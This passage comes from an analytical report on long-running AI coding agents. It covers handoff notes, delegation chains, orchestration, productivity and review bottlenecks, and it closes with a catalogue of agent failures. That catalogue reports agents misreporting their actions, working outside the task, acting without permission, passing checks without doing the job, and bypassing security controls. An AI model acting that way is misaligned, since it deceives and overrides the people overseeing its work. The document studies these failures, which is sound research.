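When agents received only the files, they needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many events as agents that also received a log or notes. They also processed 1.7 to 2.7 times as much text, which accounts for a large part of the cost of running an agent. Much of the extra work repeated what had already been done, such as inspecting the same files and running the same tests.

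The notes had less effect on the success rate, and the gains from summaries and structured notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. On the 110 tasks that were still unfinished at the handoff, the success rate with the best format was only 24–28%, depending on the model.

In 61 cases the first agent had already solved the problem when the researchers interrupted it, so the successor only had to leave the solution intact. Devstral spoiled 14 of these solutions when it had only the files, and one when it had a summary. An agent that doesn't know why the code was written that way may try to fix something that already works.

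This study compares kinds of handoff with each other, not with an uninterrupted agent, so it doesn't measure everything lost through an interruption. The event and text counts also leave out the work of writing the notes, although this was presumably small compared with the work saved. The models were small, and stronger ones may lose less.

For agents, the full log saved the most events, but a person who takes over can't use it in the same way. The median starting prompt with a log was 87,000 characters, about an hour of reading at the speed given earlier. A structured note added around 2,800 characters to the task description, or about two minutes of reading.

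A progress note for the returns system, based on the fields KC and Budathoki used, might look like this:

| Field | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Changed the refund calculation in two files | The successor repeats or overwrites the work |
| Last test | Ran the refund tests; the gift-card case failed | It assumes that everything passes, or tests everything again |
| Failed attempts | Refunding to the card doesn't work, because gift-card orders have none | It tries the same thing |
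| Doubts | Returns of part of an order may be broken | It builds on a guess as if it were a fact |
| Things to undo | A made-up customer is still in the test data | It mistakes leftovers for part of the system |
| Next step | Send gift-card refunds back to the gift card | It plans the whole job again |

In the experiment, software filled in the facts it could take directly from the logs, such as the changed files and the last test command, and a model wrote the rest. This division seems sensible because a model can misreport whether a test passed. But fixed fields can lose information. In one case, the structured note left the test status unclear and the successor failed, while successors given the log or the summary succeeded. In another case, only the successor given the structured note succeeded.

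Successors sometimes trusted a note too much and continued an unproductive approach, even though KC and Budathoki had instructed them to treat notes as evidence to check against the files, and the original task as the final authority on what was required. Without that instruction, though, an early misunderstanding could pass from session to session.

### The report that comes back

On Wednesday the developer needs to know what changed, including anything outside the code. If the agent installed a library or scheduled a nightly job, a list of edited files won't show it. The developer also needs evidence that the changes work, such as test results or a recording of someone requesting a return.

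Open decisions come next, such as a 30-day deadline for returns that the agent had to choose itself. If the report states the deadline, the developer can change it in a minute. If it doesn't, the shop may not learn of the deadline until a customer complains. The agent should also report its doubts so that the developer knows where to look first. For example, if the agent never tried the labels on the courier's real system, the developer should test them before rereading code that already has good tests.

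Evidence is most useful when the reader can trace it to its source. Lan and colleagues required subagents to attach a source to every important conclusion, and after training, their main agent often opened those sources to check the conclusions. On one benchmark, opening web pages made up 26.4% of its tool calls, compared with 11.1% for new searches.

An agent can't report a decision it never noticed making, such as leaving tax out of a price. A worked example in the report that shows every amount in one complete refund gives the developer a chance to spot what is missing.

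### Authority, responsibility and verification

Handoffs get harder to follow when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the returns agent gives label printing to a delivery company's agent, and that agent passes the address checks to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for chains like this.

Their rule is that each agent passes on only the authority the next one needs. The delivery agent might be able to read the addresses of customers with an open return, but not change them or see other orders. Its access would end with the task, or earlier if a monitor detected something suspicious. Someone who tricked the last agent in the chain would then gain very little.

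An agent is responsible for the work it delegates. The delivery agent has to check the address agent's work, sign a record of the check and answer for any mistakes, without blaming its subcontractor. At certain points, which the paper calls liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the person. An agent has no money of its own, so accepting liability only means something if a company, an insurer or a deposit covers it. The paper also warns against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame, which is a real danger when approvals work as badly as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

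Tomašev and colleagues propose breaking a task down until a person or a machine can check each part, and agreeing before work starts on what evidence each check needs. "Print the correct address" meets this standard, but "make returns pleasant" is too vague to check. An agent that couldn't supply the evidence would have to decline the job. But some qualities belong only to the whole, so every part of the returns system could pass its test while customers still find the process confusing. More parts also mean more checks, which AI chains are meant to avoid, so the rule works best where the checks are automatic.

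*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) calls the paper a "comprehensive empirical study", but the paper contains no experiments. *AESP* (2026) correctly describes the paper as conceptual and maps its parts to mechanisms in a protocol for agents that handle money. This mapping makes the ideas more concrete but doesn't show that they help.

Other work indirectly supports some of the simpler proposals. Tomašev and colleagues want a standard format for saving partial work so that another agent can resume it, and the handoff experiment suggests that such records save effort. The citations in *SearchSwarm* resemble the checkable evidence that Tomašev and colleagues call for, though nobody measured the effect of citations alone. The more elaborate proposals, such as agents that bid for tasks and put down deposits, seem untested in real work. Zhu and Cai's standard for granting authority requires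 evidence of side effects as well as results, but they call it a heuristic that nobody has measured.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something people didn't expect. For example, an agent that may edit the returns page could redesign the whole page. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) therefore studies both how much authority people give agents and whether agents use it as people expect.

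### Symphony: tasks in place of sessions

OpenAI's engineers found that most people could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at once, and that beyond that they forgot which session was doing what (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026, *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*). By the fan-out formula given earlier, this limit would mean that each session needed attention a fifth to a third of the time.

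The team built Symphony, which connects agents to a task tracker, the kind of board on which software teams list their work. The process goes like this:

1. Someone writes a task on the board.
2. Symphony creates a separate workspace for it and starts an agent there, or waits if the task depends on another that isn't finished.
3. If the agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it.
4. The agent usually moves the task to a column for human review and attaches its evidence. Product managers and designers who request a feature get a video of it working.

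People now brief an agent through the task description, and the agent reports back with a review packet. An agent can also study the code, propose a plan and, once a person approves it, split the plan into a tree of smaller tasks. When agents notice unrelated problems, they add new tasks for people to consider.

On some teams, the number of code changes merged into the main program rose by 500% in the first three weeks. This is the only measured effect that Kotliarskyi and colleagues report, and it is weak evidence of higher productivity. They don't say how many teams saw such a rise, and they report no comparison group. They also give no figures for review time or for how many of the changes later needed repair. Symphony also made speculative ideas easier to try, so the average change may have become less valuable.

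The engineers also lost the ability to nudge an agent while it worked, and sometimes the result "completely missed the mark". They responded by improving the tests, tools and documentation so that the next agent would succeed. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, the engineer who built the system says that when a task was too loosely defined, he rewrites the description and moves the task to a column called "Rework", and the agent starts from scratch. This fits the earlier finding that models do better with complete instructions in a fresh conversation than with corrections added to an old one.

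A stress test showed how much Symphony relies on preparation. Its builder made a simple to-do app with no set-up for agents, and had one agent file feature requests in an endless loop. The agents that picked them up constantly broke each other's work and got stuck resolving conflicts. OpenAI's own project already had extensive tests and documentation, so agents given a short task description there could find a lot of information that the to-do app lacked.

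### Instruction files, memory and company data

People can supply the context shared by all tasks just once, for example in the instruction files described earlier. Symphony's file, WORKFLOW.md, holds the team's settings and standing instructions, which Symphony combines with each task description. The team stores this file with the code, so everyone can see who changed a rule and when.

With memory across sessions, the software saves facts or preferences from one session and supplies them in later ones, often without anyone deliberately writing them down. This memory can include things people wouldn't think to put in a file, such as the developer's dislike of new libraries, but people are less likely to have checked what it contains.

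An agent connected to company data can look up information when it needs it. OpenAI sells these connections as plugins, which can also include reusable instructions that it calls skills. A salesperson's agent could use a plugin to read a customer's past proposals before drafting a new one.

Companies that use AI heavily also use these features more. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks business customers each month by how much text its models produce per active user and compares the top 10% with firms near the middle.

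| Measure | Top 10% of firms | Typical firms |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who use plugins each week | 21% | 9% |
| Active users who use skills each week | 19% | 3% |
| Output per active user in June (typical = 1) | 8.3 | 1 |

The gap in output was only 2.6-fold in January. OpenAI advises companies to connect agents to their data and tools, but these figures are correlations. Firms with enthusiastic users or suitable work may adopt plugins because they already use AI heavily. The amount of text is also a poor measure of value, since agents produce a lot of it whether or not the work is good.

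Having more plugin users can't by itself explain most of the gap. Even if plugin users produced the same amount at both kinds of firm and everyone else produced nothing, output per user would be only 21/9 = 2.3 times as high at the top firms. The same calculation for skills gives 19/3 = 6.3. Heavy users at the top firms must also be doing something else differently.

### Stale memory and privacy

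Saved context goes out of date. Suppose the shop decides to refund delivery charges on faulty goods, but the agent's memory still contains the old rule. The agent might have asked if it had no rule, but now it has no reason to. A stale memory can therefore do more harm than a missing one.

It helps to store a date and a source with each fact, and to have the agent check the source before doing anything important. Facts that change often, such as prices, are better left in the company's database for the agent to look up. Reasons and preferences are better suited to the file, because they change more slowly and may not be recorded anywhere else. It also helps to delete old entries, because if the file contains both the old refund rule and the new one, the agent has to guess which applies.

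Every added source of context also exposes more information. An agent building the shop's returns system needs to know how the shop stores its orders, but it can test the system with invented customer names and addresses instead of real ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting access to particular records and operations, for example letting an agent read open returns but not edit them. They also point out that people who monitor agents may see private data in the logs. A trusted service could confirm progress without showing the logs, or the agent could prove cryptographically, without revealing the data, that it carried out a calculation correctly. Such proofs add cost and delay, and they can't show that the agent did what the person wanted.

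Notes between agents raise the same issue. A full log contains everything the first agent saw, including any customer address that appeared during testing. Notes with fixed fields are easier to inspect and filter before they go to an outside company's agent.

### Continuous conversation

All of these documents assume that people and agents take turns. The AI company Thinking Machines considers turn-taking the main problem. Its *Interaction Models* argues, in a section called "The collaboration bottleneck", that people usually can't specify everything in advance and that current models take in nothing new while they produce an answer. This limits how much people and models can communicate, as email does when people try to settle a serious disagreement.

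The term seems to originate there. Envisioning's glossary entry *Collaboration Bottleneck* dates the term to 2025 but names no earlier source, and its definition closely follows the company's wording.

Thinking Machines built a model that listens, watches and speaks at the same time. It processes input and output in slices of 200 milliseconds, so it can interrupt, or react to something it sees while the person is silent. It hands longer work, along with the whole conversation, to a second model in the background. The first model keeps talking in the meantime and brings in the results when they fit.

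In the company's tests, the model responded after 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 for the fastest rival. It scored 77.8 on a benchmark of conversational timing, which includes interruptions and background speech, while the next best model scored 54.3. On a test of intelligence and following instructions in speech, it scored 43.4, higher than the other models that answer immediately but lower than the 48.5 that GPT-realtime-2.0 reached when given time to reason. It scored 54.0 on questions about live video, behind a model from the Chinese company Alibaba at 59.0.

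These results show that the model is good at conversation. None of the tests measured whether people complete a real job faster or better than they would with a written brief, so the argument about the bottleneck is plausible but untested. Thinking Machines also quotes another developer, which found that the benefits of its own model were less clear in hands-on use, partly because some users found it too slow, and that long independent runs brought out more of the model's coding ability. Thinking Machines sees this as a sign that developers have neglected live use, but it could equally mean that independent runs suit coding better.

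Live conversation occupies the person for as long as it lasts, however quickly the agent responds. In the earlier download button example, the developer spent 25 minutes on a job that took an hour by hand. Suppose a five-minute conversation replaced the six-minute brief and cut review from 15 minutes to 10 because the question of tax came up while they talked. The total would fall to 19 minutes, and output per human hour would rise from 2.4 to about 3.2 times the by-hand rate. If the developer instead kept talking to the agent throughout its 35 minutes of work, most of the gain would disappear.

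The background model may also do worse when instructions arrive in pieces, as the models in the earlier experiments did. Thinking Machines passes the full conversation to the background model and does not report testing for this. A safer approach would be to end the conversation with a written brief, have the person confirm it, and start the long run from the brief alone.

Live exchange suits work where people discover what they want by reacting to something, such as choosing a logo or laying out the returns page. It also suits problems that are easier to show than to describe, such as a label printer that keeps jamming. OpenAI's Symphony team still uses interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and work that needs strong judgement, although those sessions are turn-based rather than live. Very long sessions are still difficult for the live model because audio and video quickly fill its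 context window.

A written brief is better for work that takes hours, that tests can check, or that several agents share. The returns system needs both a live session and a written brief. The developer and the owner could settle the page layout and the rule on delivery charges in a live session on Monday morning. They would still have to write the rule down, because neither the agent in Tuesday's replacement session nor whoever maintains the system next year will have heard the conversation.

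## Do longer runs raise output, or does the delay move to review?

Longer runs and better handoffs are worthwhile only if people get more finished work for each hour they spend. Few studies measure this directly. Most count how much agents produce, but reviewers may reject the work or take days to reach it.

### Experiments with random assignment

METR's November 2026 pilot, described earlier, in which people sped up a training script, comes closest to answering this question. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

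Random assignment rules out the possibility that better programmers picked the better model. But this was a trial of the method, published as a research note with less review than METR's full studies. The result could also mean that Fable 5 needed less help or that it had better ideas for the script.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank. Those with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker. Their ads had better text but worse images, and performed about as well overall as the human pairs' ads when run on the social network X. The agent generated images with DALL-E 3, an old model, so the image result may be out of date.

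People with an agent also sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner. They made 62% fewer direct edits to the text, so they seem to have spent their effort on directing the agent instead. More messages accompanied more output here, which suggests that exchanging messages doesn't always reduce productivity.

### METR's slowdown result and its follow-ups

METR's best-known finding was the opposite, but it is now out of date. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

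METR started a second trial that August, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

The true gain was probably larger, because developers kept some of the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on eight equally long tasks and 60% on two others. The average saving is 20%, but a trial that excludes the last two will measure 10%. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,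 which made working without AI less attractive.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. Developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help. But even 12% is modest, so the withheld tasks would have to be quite unlike the submitted ones for the average gain to be very large.

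People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier finding that developers can feel faster than they are.

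### Code produced and work accepted

Measuring output by the amount of code gives even larger numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output.

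In a simple model of this kind, where code accounts for a third of what goes into research, eight times as much code only doubles output ($8^{1/3} = 2$), because extra code is worth less and less without more ideas and experiments. If each new line is worth only half as much as an old one, output rises by a factor of only $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the modelling assumptions or the conclusion.

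Outsiders can't easily tell whether longer runs raise output or move the delay to review. METR staff examined internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway.

Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor's merged work would have taken more than 24 hours by hand on a small but growing share of days. The measure counts only accepted changes, but it leaves out the time colleagues spent reviewing them.

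The best independent field study is *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University. It compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from a coding agent, then subtracted the change over the same months in similar projects that had not adopted one. Most of the adopting projects began using agents in the spring or summer of 2025. The study separated projects with no sign of earlier AI use from those whose developers already had AI in their code editors.

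| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI tool | AI editor already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

Agents seem to have added a lot of code only where they were the first AI tool. The estimates in the second column are uncertain because they cover just 117 projects. At the 95% confidence level, the change in commits there could be anywhere from a 14% fall to a 23% rise, and the increase in warnings could be due to chance.

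Output in the month of adoption is also a misleading measure of gains. In projects with no earlier AI tool, commits more than doubled that month, but a team may try an agent because it has a busy month ahead. The rise in complexity lasted longer, and it adds work later, when someone has to understand the code. However, complexity and warnings had already begun to differ between the groups in some months before adoption.

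None of these outcomes measures whether a reviewer wanted the work. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that pull requests written with AI help are merged less than half as often as those written by people. Lines works for LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. But an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code.

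These acceptance rates may differ because people screened some of the work first. Nobody filters an agent's benchmark answers, but a developer who uses Claude Code may read the change, fix it and discard failures before anyone else sees them. A high acceptance rate can therefore leave out a lot of earlier review.

Output can still rise when the acceptance rate is low. Suppose a team used to propose ten changes a week and accept nine. With agents, it proposes 30 and accepts 45% of them, or 13.5. Accepted work has risen by half, but reviewers now read 2.2 changes for every one they accept, up from 1.1.

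In Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, code repositories that adopted the company's AI tool, Rovo Dev, merged 19% more pull requests a month than similar ones that didn't. This is believable, but Atlassian was studying its own product, and a count of merged changes doesn't show how long each one took to review.

### The one comparison of long and short runs

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* compares runs of different lengths, whereas the studies so far compare models, tools or the people who use them. It uses records from companies whose developers use Claude Code. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring engineering work. In its data from spring 2026, the median run lasted about a minute, and one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes.

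The shortest 90% of runs averaged 0.016 merged pull requests each, or about one for every 60 runs, and the longest 0.1% averaged 0.178, or about one for every six. Commits per run rose about 20-fold. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive.

Longer runs produced more merged changes per run, but the longest lasted far more than 20 times as long as a typical short one, so they produced fewer per minute. Agent time may be cheap enough for this not to matter. Human time matters more. Merged changes per run rose about 11-fold, so long runs save human time per merged change only if each takes less than 11 times as much human time as a short one. If a short run takes two minutes of prompting and checking, a long run has to take less than 22.

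Jellyfish doesn't report how long people spent on review, but its figures for lines of code suggest that 22 minutes could be hard to achieve. Long runs with little human involvement added about 11,800 lines on average, which would take nearly five hours to read at the earlier estimate of 40 lines a minute. Long runs with a lot of human involvement added only about 1,000 lines, or 25 minutes of reading. Jellyfish acknowledges that the runs with little involvement may include agents that drifted from the task.

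Some of the difference also comes from how Jellyfish measures supervision, which is as the share of a run during which a person is active. Five minutes of attention is all of a five-minute run but about 5% of a 94-minute one, so long runs will look lightly supervised even when people give them as much attention as short ones.

A long run doesn't always involve a lot of work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another only checked something every ten minutes. People also choose which tasks to leave running. If they keep long runs for large, well-specified features, those runs will produce more changes even if running longer doesn't itself raise output.

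| Study | What differed | Who decided | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 pilot | The model | Chance | Human time to reach the same result |
| METR, trials begun in 2025 | AI allowed or not | Chance | Time per task |
| Ju and Aral | A human or an AI partner | Chance | Ads per worker and their quality |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agent adopted or not | The projects | Commits, lines and code quality |
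| Atlassian | Its tool adopted or not | The adopters | Merged changes |
| Jellyfish Research | Length of run | Users and their tasks | Commits and merged changes per run |

No study in the table assigned run lengths at random. The experiment with 48 people described earlier comes closest. In it, checking an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5%, so shorter stretches between checks saved time, at least on those tasks.

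### When the queue forms at review

If agents write faster but people review at the same speed, work should pile up at review. Faros, another company that sells measurement tools, reports this pattern when it compares teams that use AI heavily with teams that use it little. Dubach gives the results of Faros' 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, and Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the 2026 study of 22,000.

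| Heavy compared with light AI use | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +21% | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged | +98% | +16.2% |
| Size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +441.5% |

The columns don't show a trend because the two studies cover different sets of companies, as Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) warns. But in both studies, heavy users of AI completed more tasks and their changes spent much longer in review. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* adds that the median wait for a first review was 156.6% longer in 2026.

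An increase of 441.5% means changes spent 5.4 times as long in review. This is elapsed time, so reviewers did not necessarily work 5.4 times as hard. Changes were 51% larger, which explains a factor of 1.5 if reading time grows in proportion to size. The remaining factor of 3.6 would come from code that is harder to review or, more likely, from changes waiting for a reviewer.

A modest increase in work can make waits grow this much. In a standard queueing model, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time takes five times as long to return a change as to review it. If 16.2% more changes arrive, the reviewer is busy 93% of the time and the delay grows to 14 times the review time, nearly three times what it was. Small improvements help just as much. If the reviewer then became 10% faster, the delay would fall by more than half. But if each review took 51% longer on top of the 16.2% increase in changes,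 the reviewer couldn't keep up.

Teams in that position have to review less closely or skip some reviews. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog post about the Faros data, reports that merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Those changes had no review delay, but they also lost whatever protection a review would have given.

Faros reports 242.7% more production incidents, such as outages, per pull request but only 57.9% more per month. If both figures described the same teams in the same way, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but it rose. Perhaps Faros averaged ratios across teams, so a few teams with very few changes had a large effect. Heavy AI users may also differ from light users in other ways, such as the kind of software they build. I trust the direction of the review figures much more than their size, and they don't measure run length.

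Evidence from outside software companies suggests that the delay can also move past review. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need for help verifying AI's output. The work came largely from Google, which sells AI to scientists but has no obvious reason to exaggerate a backlog.

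METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a tabletop exercise, in which its researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI that could do tasks that take people about 200 hours. They expected feedback from colleagues, data collection and experiments to take up most of a project. Today these often overlap with coding. Suppose coding takes ten days, and outside advisers need five days to comment while it continues. If coding shrinks to one day, the project still takes at least five, so a tenfold speed-up in coding at most halves the total time. The researchers know this work well, but they were speculating and didn't measure anything.

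### Is verification the limit for the whole economy?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this argument from one team to the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The "measurability gap" is their term for the widening difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.

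The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples are invented.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: converting old order files to a new format | Runaway Risk Zone: setting next year's prices for 10,000 products |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone: mending a customer's torn coat | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding whether to trust a new business partner |

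Catalini and colleagues are mainly concerned about the Runaway Risk Zone. They predict that companies will use unverified work because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk. Measured output would then rise faster than useful output. For example, a shop that lets an agent set all its prices saves money now but may not discover for a year whether the prices were good. Its competitors feel pressure to do the same.

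They also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so companies that automate junior jobs train fewer future experts. Senior experts write down what they know, and companies use it to train AI that replaces them.

The argument explains why agents first succeeded at tasks people can check in seconds, such as short pieces of code. But it is a theory, and much depends on how fast the cost of verification falls. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) summarises the paper as claiming that checking time is "fixed by biology". That is too strong, because biology limits how fast a person reads but not how much they have to read, and the paper itself recommends investing in better verification tools.

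Tests are the clearest example of how review time can be reduced. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes per change and can check 32 in an eight-hour day. If tests settle most of the doubts for 80% of the changes, so that those take one minute each, the average review time falls by three quarters to 3.8 minutes, and the reviewer can check 126 a day with no change in human ability. But the other 20% of changes now take up nearly 80% of the reviewer's time. By Amdahl's law, even if the easy changes needed no review at all, the limit would be 160 a day. The changes that METR's maintainers would have rejected had all passed their tests, so the share that still needs full review can be large.

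Mathematical proofs give stronger assurance than tests. A program called a proof checker can confirm that, for every possible order, a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. To check that property, the reviewer needs to read only the statement the agent proved, not the code. But the statement may be the wrong one. If the shop shouldn't refund delivery charges, a proof that refunds never exceed the total payment won't reveal whether the code refunds them.

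AI reviewers are harder to assess. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain an error, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of errors of every kind. Then 2% of changes still have an error after review. But if half of the errors come from a fact that neither agent has, the reviewer catches 80% of only the other half, and 6% of changes still have an error. A second reviewer of the same kind reduces this to 5.2%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. This is a reason to give reviewers different information, but AI review is still useful without it, since one reviewer removes 40% of the errors even in this case.

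In the companies Faros studied in 2026, an AI agent reviewed a quarter of pull requests, but review still took far longer on teams that used AI heavily. The delay might have been worse without the AI reviewers, so this is only weak evidence that they don't reduce it.

How much checking people do also depends on the work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may also have checked answers without telling ChatGPT. So the people whose time is scarcest seem to have the most checking to do, as the theory would predict.

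Catalini and colleagues go further and say that intelligence no longer limits growth, which seems premature. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two best, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In work like this, better models would still help, partly because reviewers would have fewer faults to find.

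### The strain of supervising several tools

Reviewers can also lose concentration before they run out of time. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's mental capacity. They surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

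The type of work seemed to matter as well as the amount. Mindful Leader, a training organisation, reports that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 19% more information overload than people who used AI to replace tasks. People with brain fry reported 39% more major errors than those without, according to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Flags ‘AI Brain Fry’*.

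In Briefly's *Using too many AI tools at once*, reported productivity rose a lot when people went from one tool to two, rose less from two to three, and fell beyond three. This resembles the three to five sessions that OpenAI's engineers could comfortably manage, but the number of tools is a different measure from the number of sessions, because a person can run ten agents in one tool or use four tools that each do something simple.

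The survey can't show that oversight causes the strain. Having too much work may both exhaust people and lead them to use more AI tools, and tired people may remember more of their mistakes. At most 208 people reported brain fry, so differences between occupations, such as the 18% in software development and 26% in marketing that ITPro reports, are based on small groups. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on how to use AI.

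The researchers also didn't ask how long the agents ran between human inputs, so longer runs could ease or worsen the strain. Developers would have fewer interruptions if they gave one agent a long task and worked on something else, but if they used that time to start four more agents, they would soon have five sets of unfinished work to keep in mind.

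## How do long runs go wrong?

A long run can fail visibly, as when an agent spends the night repeating one step, or it can return work that looks finished but contains a serious fault. *Babysitting AI Agents*, an October 2026 study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, has the broadest catalogue of such failures. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents, models and coding tools. They read some of the posts to list types of failure, used a language model to look for types they had missed, and then had it label all the posts. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

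The study counts a failure only if the agent handled the task in a way the user didn't expect, for example by doing more than the user asked. Being unable to solve a problem doesn't count. Its taxonomy of these failures, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

| What went wrong | Share of reports | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| Use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using far more than the task needs (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
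| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring instructions (13.0%), departing from the plan (11.5%) |
| Accuracy of what the agent reports | 17.3% | Misreporting its actions (10.3%), misstating what is in the files or system (3.2%) |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%), acting without asking (4.2%) |
| Manner towards the user | 6.8% | Sounding too certain (3.6%) |
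| Exposing private information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | A single category |

One agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Another reported that it had updated 15 files when it had missed one. Running without progress can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

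### Why these shares are not failure rates

Of the failures people described on Reddit, 15.4% were runs that went on without progress. The posts can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't show how many runs went well.

People also tend to post about failures that annoy or surprise them. The researchers tested this by surveying 73 experienced agent users. Each person read descriptions and short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories and said which they had experienced. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports. Across all categories, the ranking by Reddit reports had almost no relation to the ranking by experience (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 means identical rankings).

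People also don't reliably recall failures. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 categories. After they read the scenarios, each category was recognised from experience by at least one person.

How common each failure appears also depends on which communities are sampled and how the reports are labeled. Running without progress came up most in communities where people run small models on their own computers. Checked against human labels, the language model found on average only about two thirds of the cases in each category. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 reports, mainly from other sites, and sorted them differently. Its largest category was overeagerness, at 43.4%.

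Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the shares must add up to 100%. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of Reddit reports about instructions and plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7%, while the share about time and resources rose. The researchers suggest that models now follow instructions better and that people give them larger tasks. But the second share could have risen just because the first fell. Suppose 31 of 100 reports concern instructions and 25 concern resources. If the instruction reports fall to 18 and nothing else changes, resources rise from 25% to 29% of reports, even though there are still only 25 of them.

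The survey is better evidence of what users encounter, but only 14 to 17 people considered each category, and they said whether a failure had ever happened to them, not how often. Even so, it revealed a mismatch between users' experience and existing research. Eleven of 17 people had experienced an agent running without making progress, but the researchers found little work on the problem. Only one of 14 had experienced exposed information, a problem with an established research field.

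### The most serious failures are the hardest to notice

Survey respondents also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious they considered a failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also considered acting without permission and misreporting actions both serious and hard to notice.

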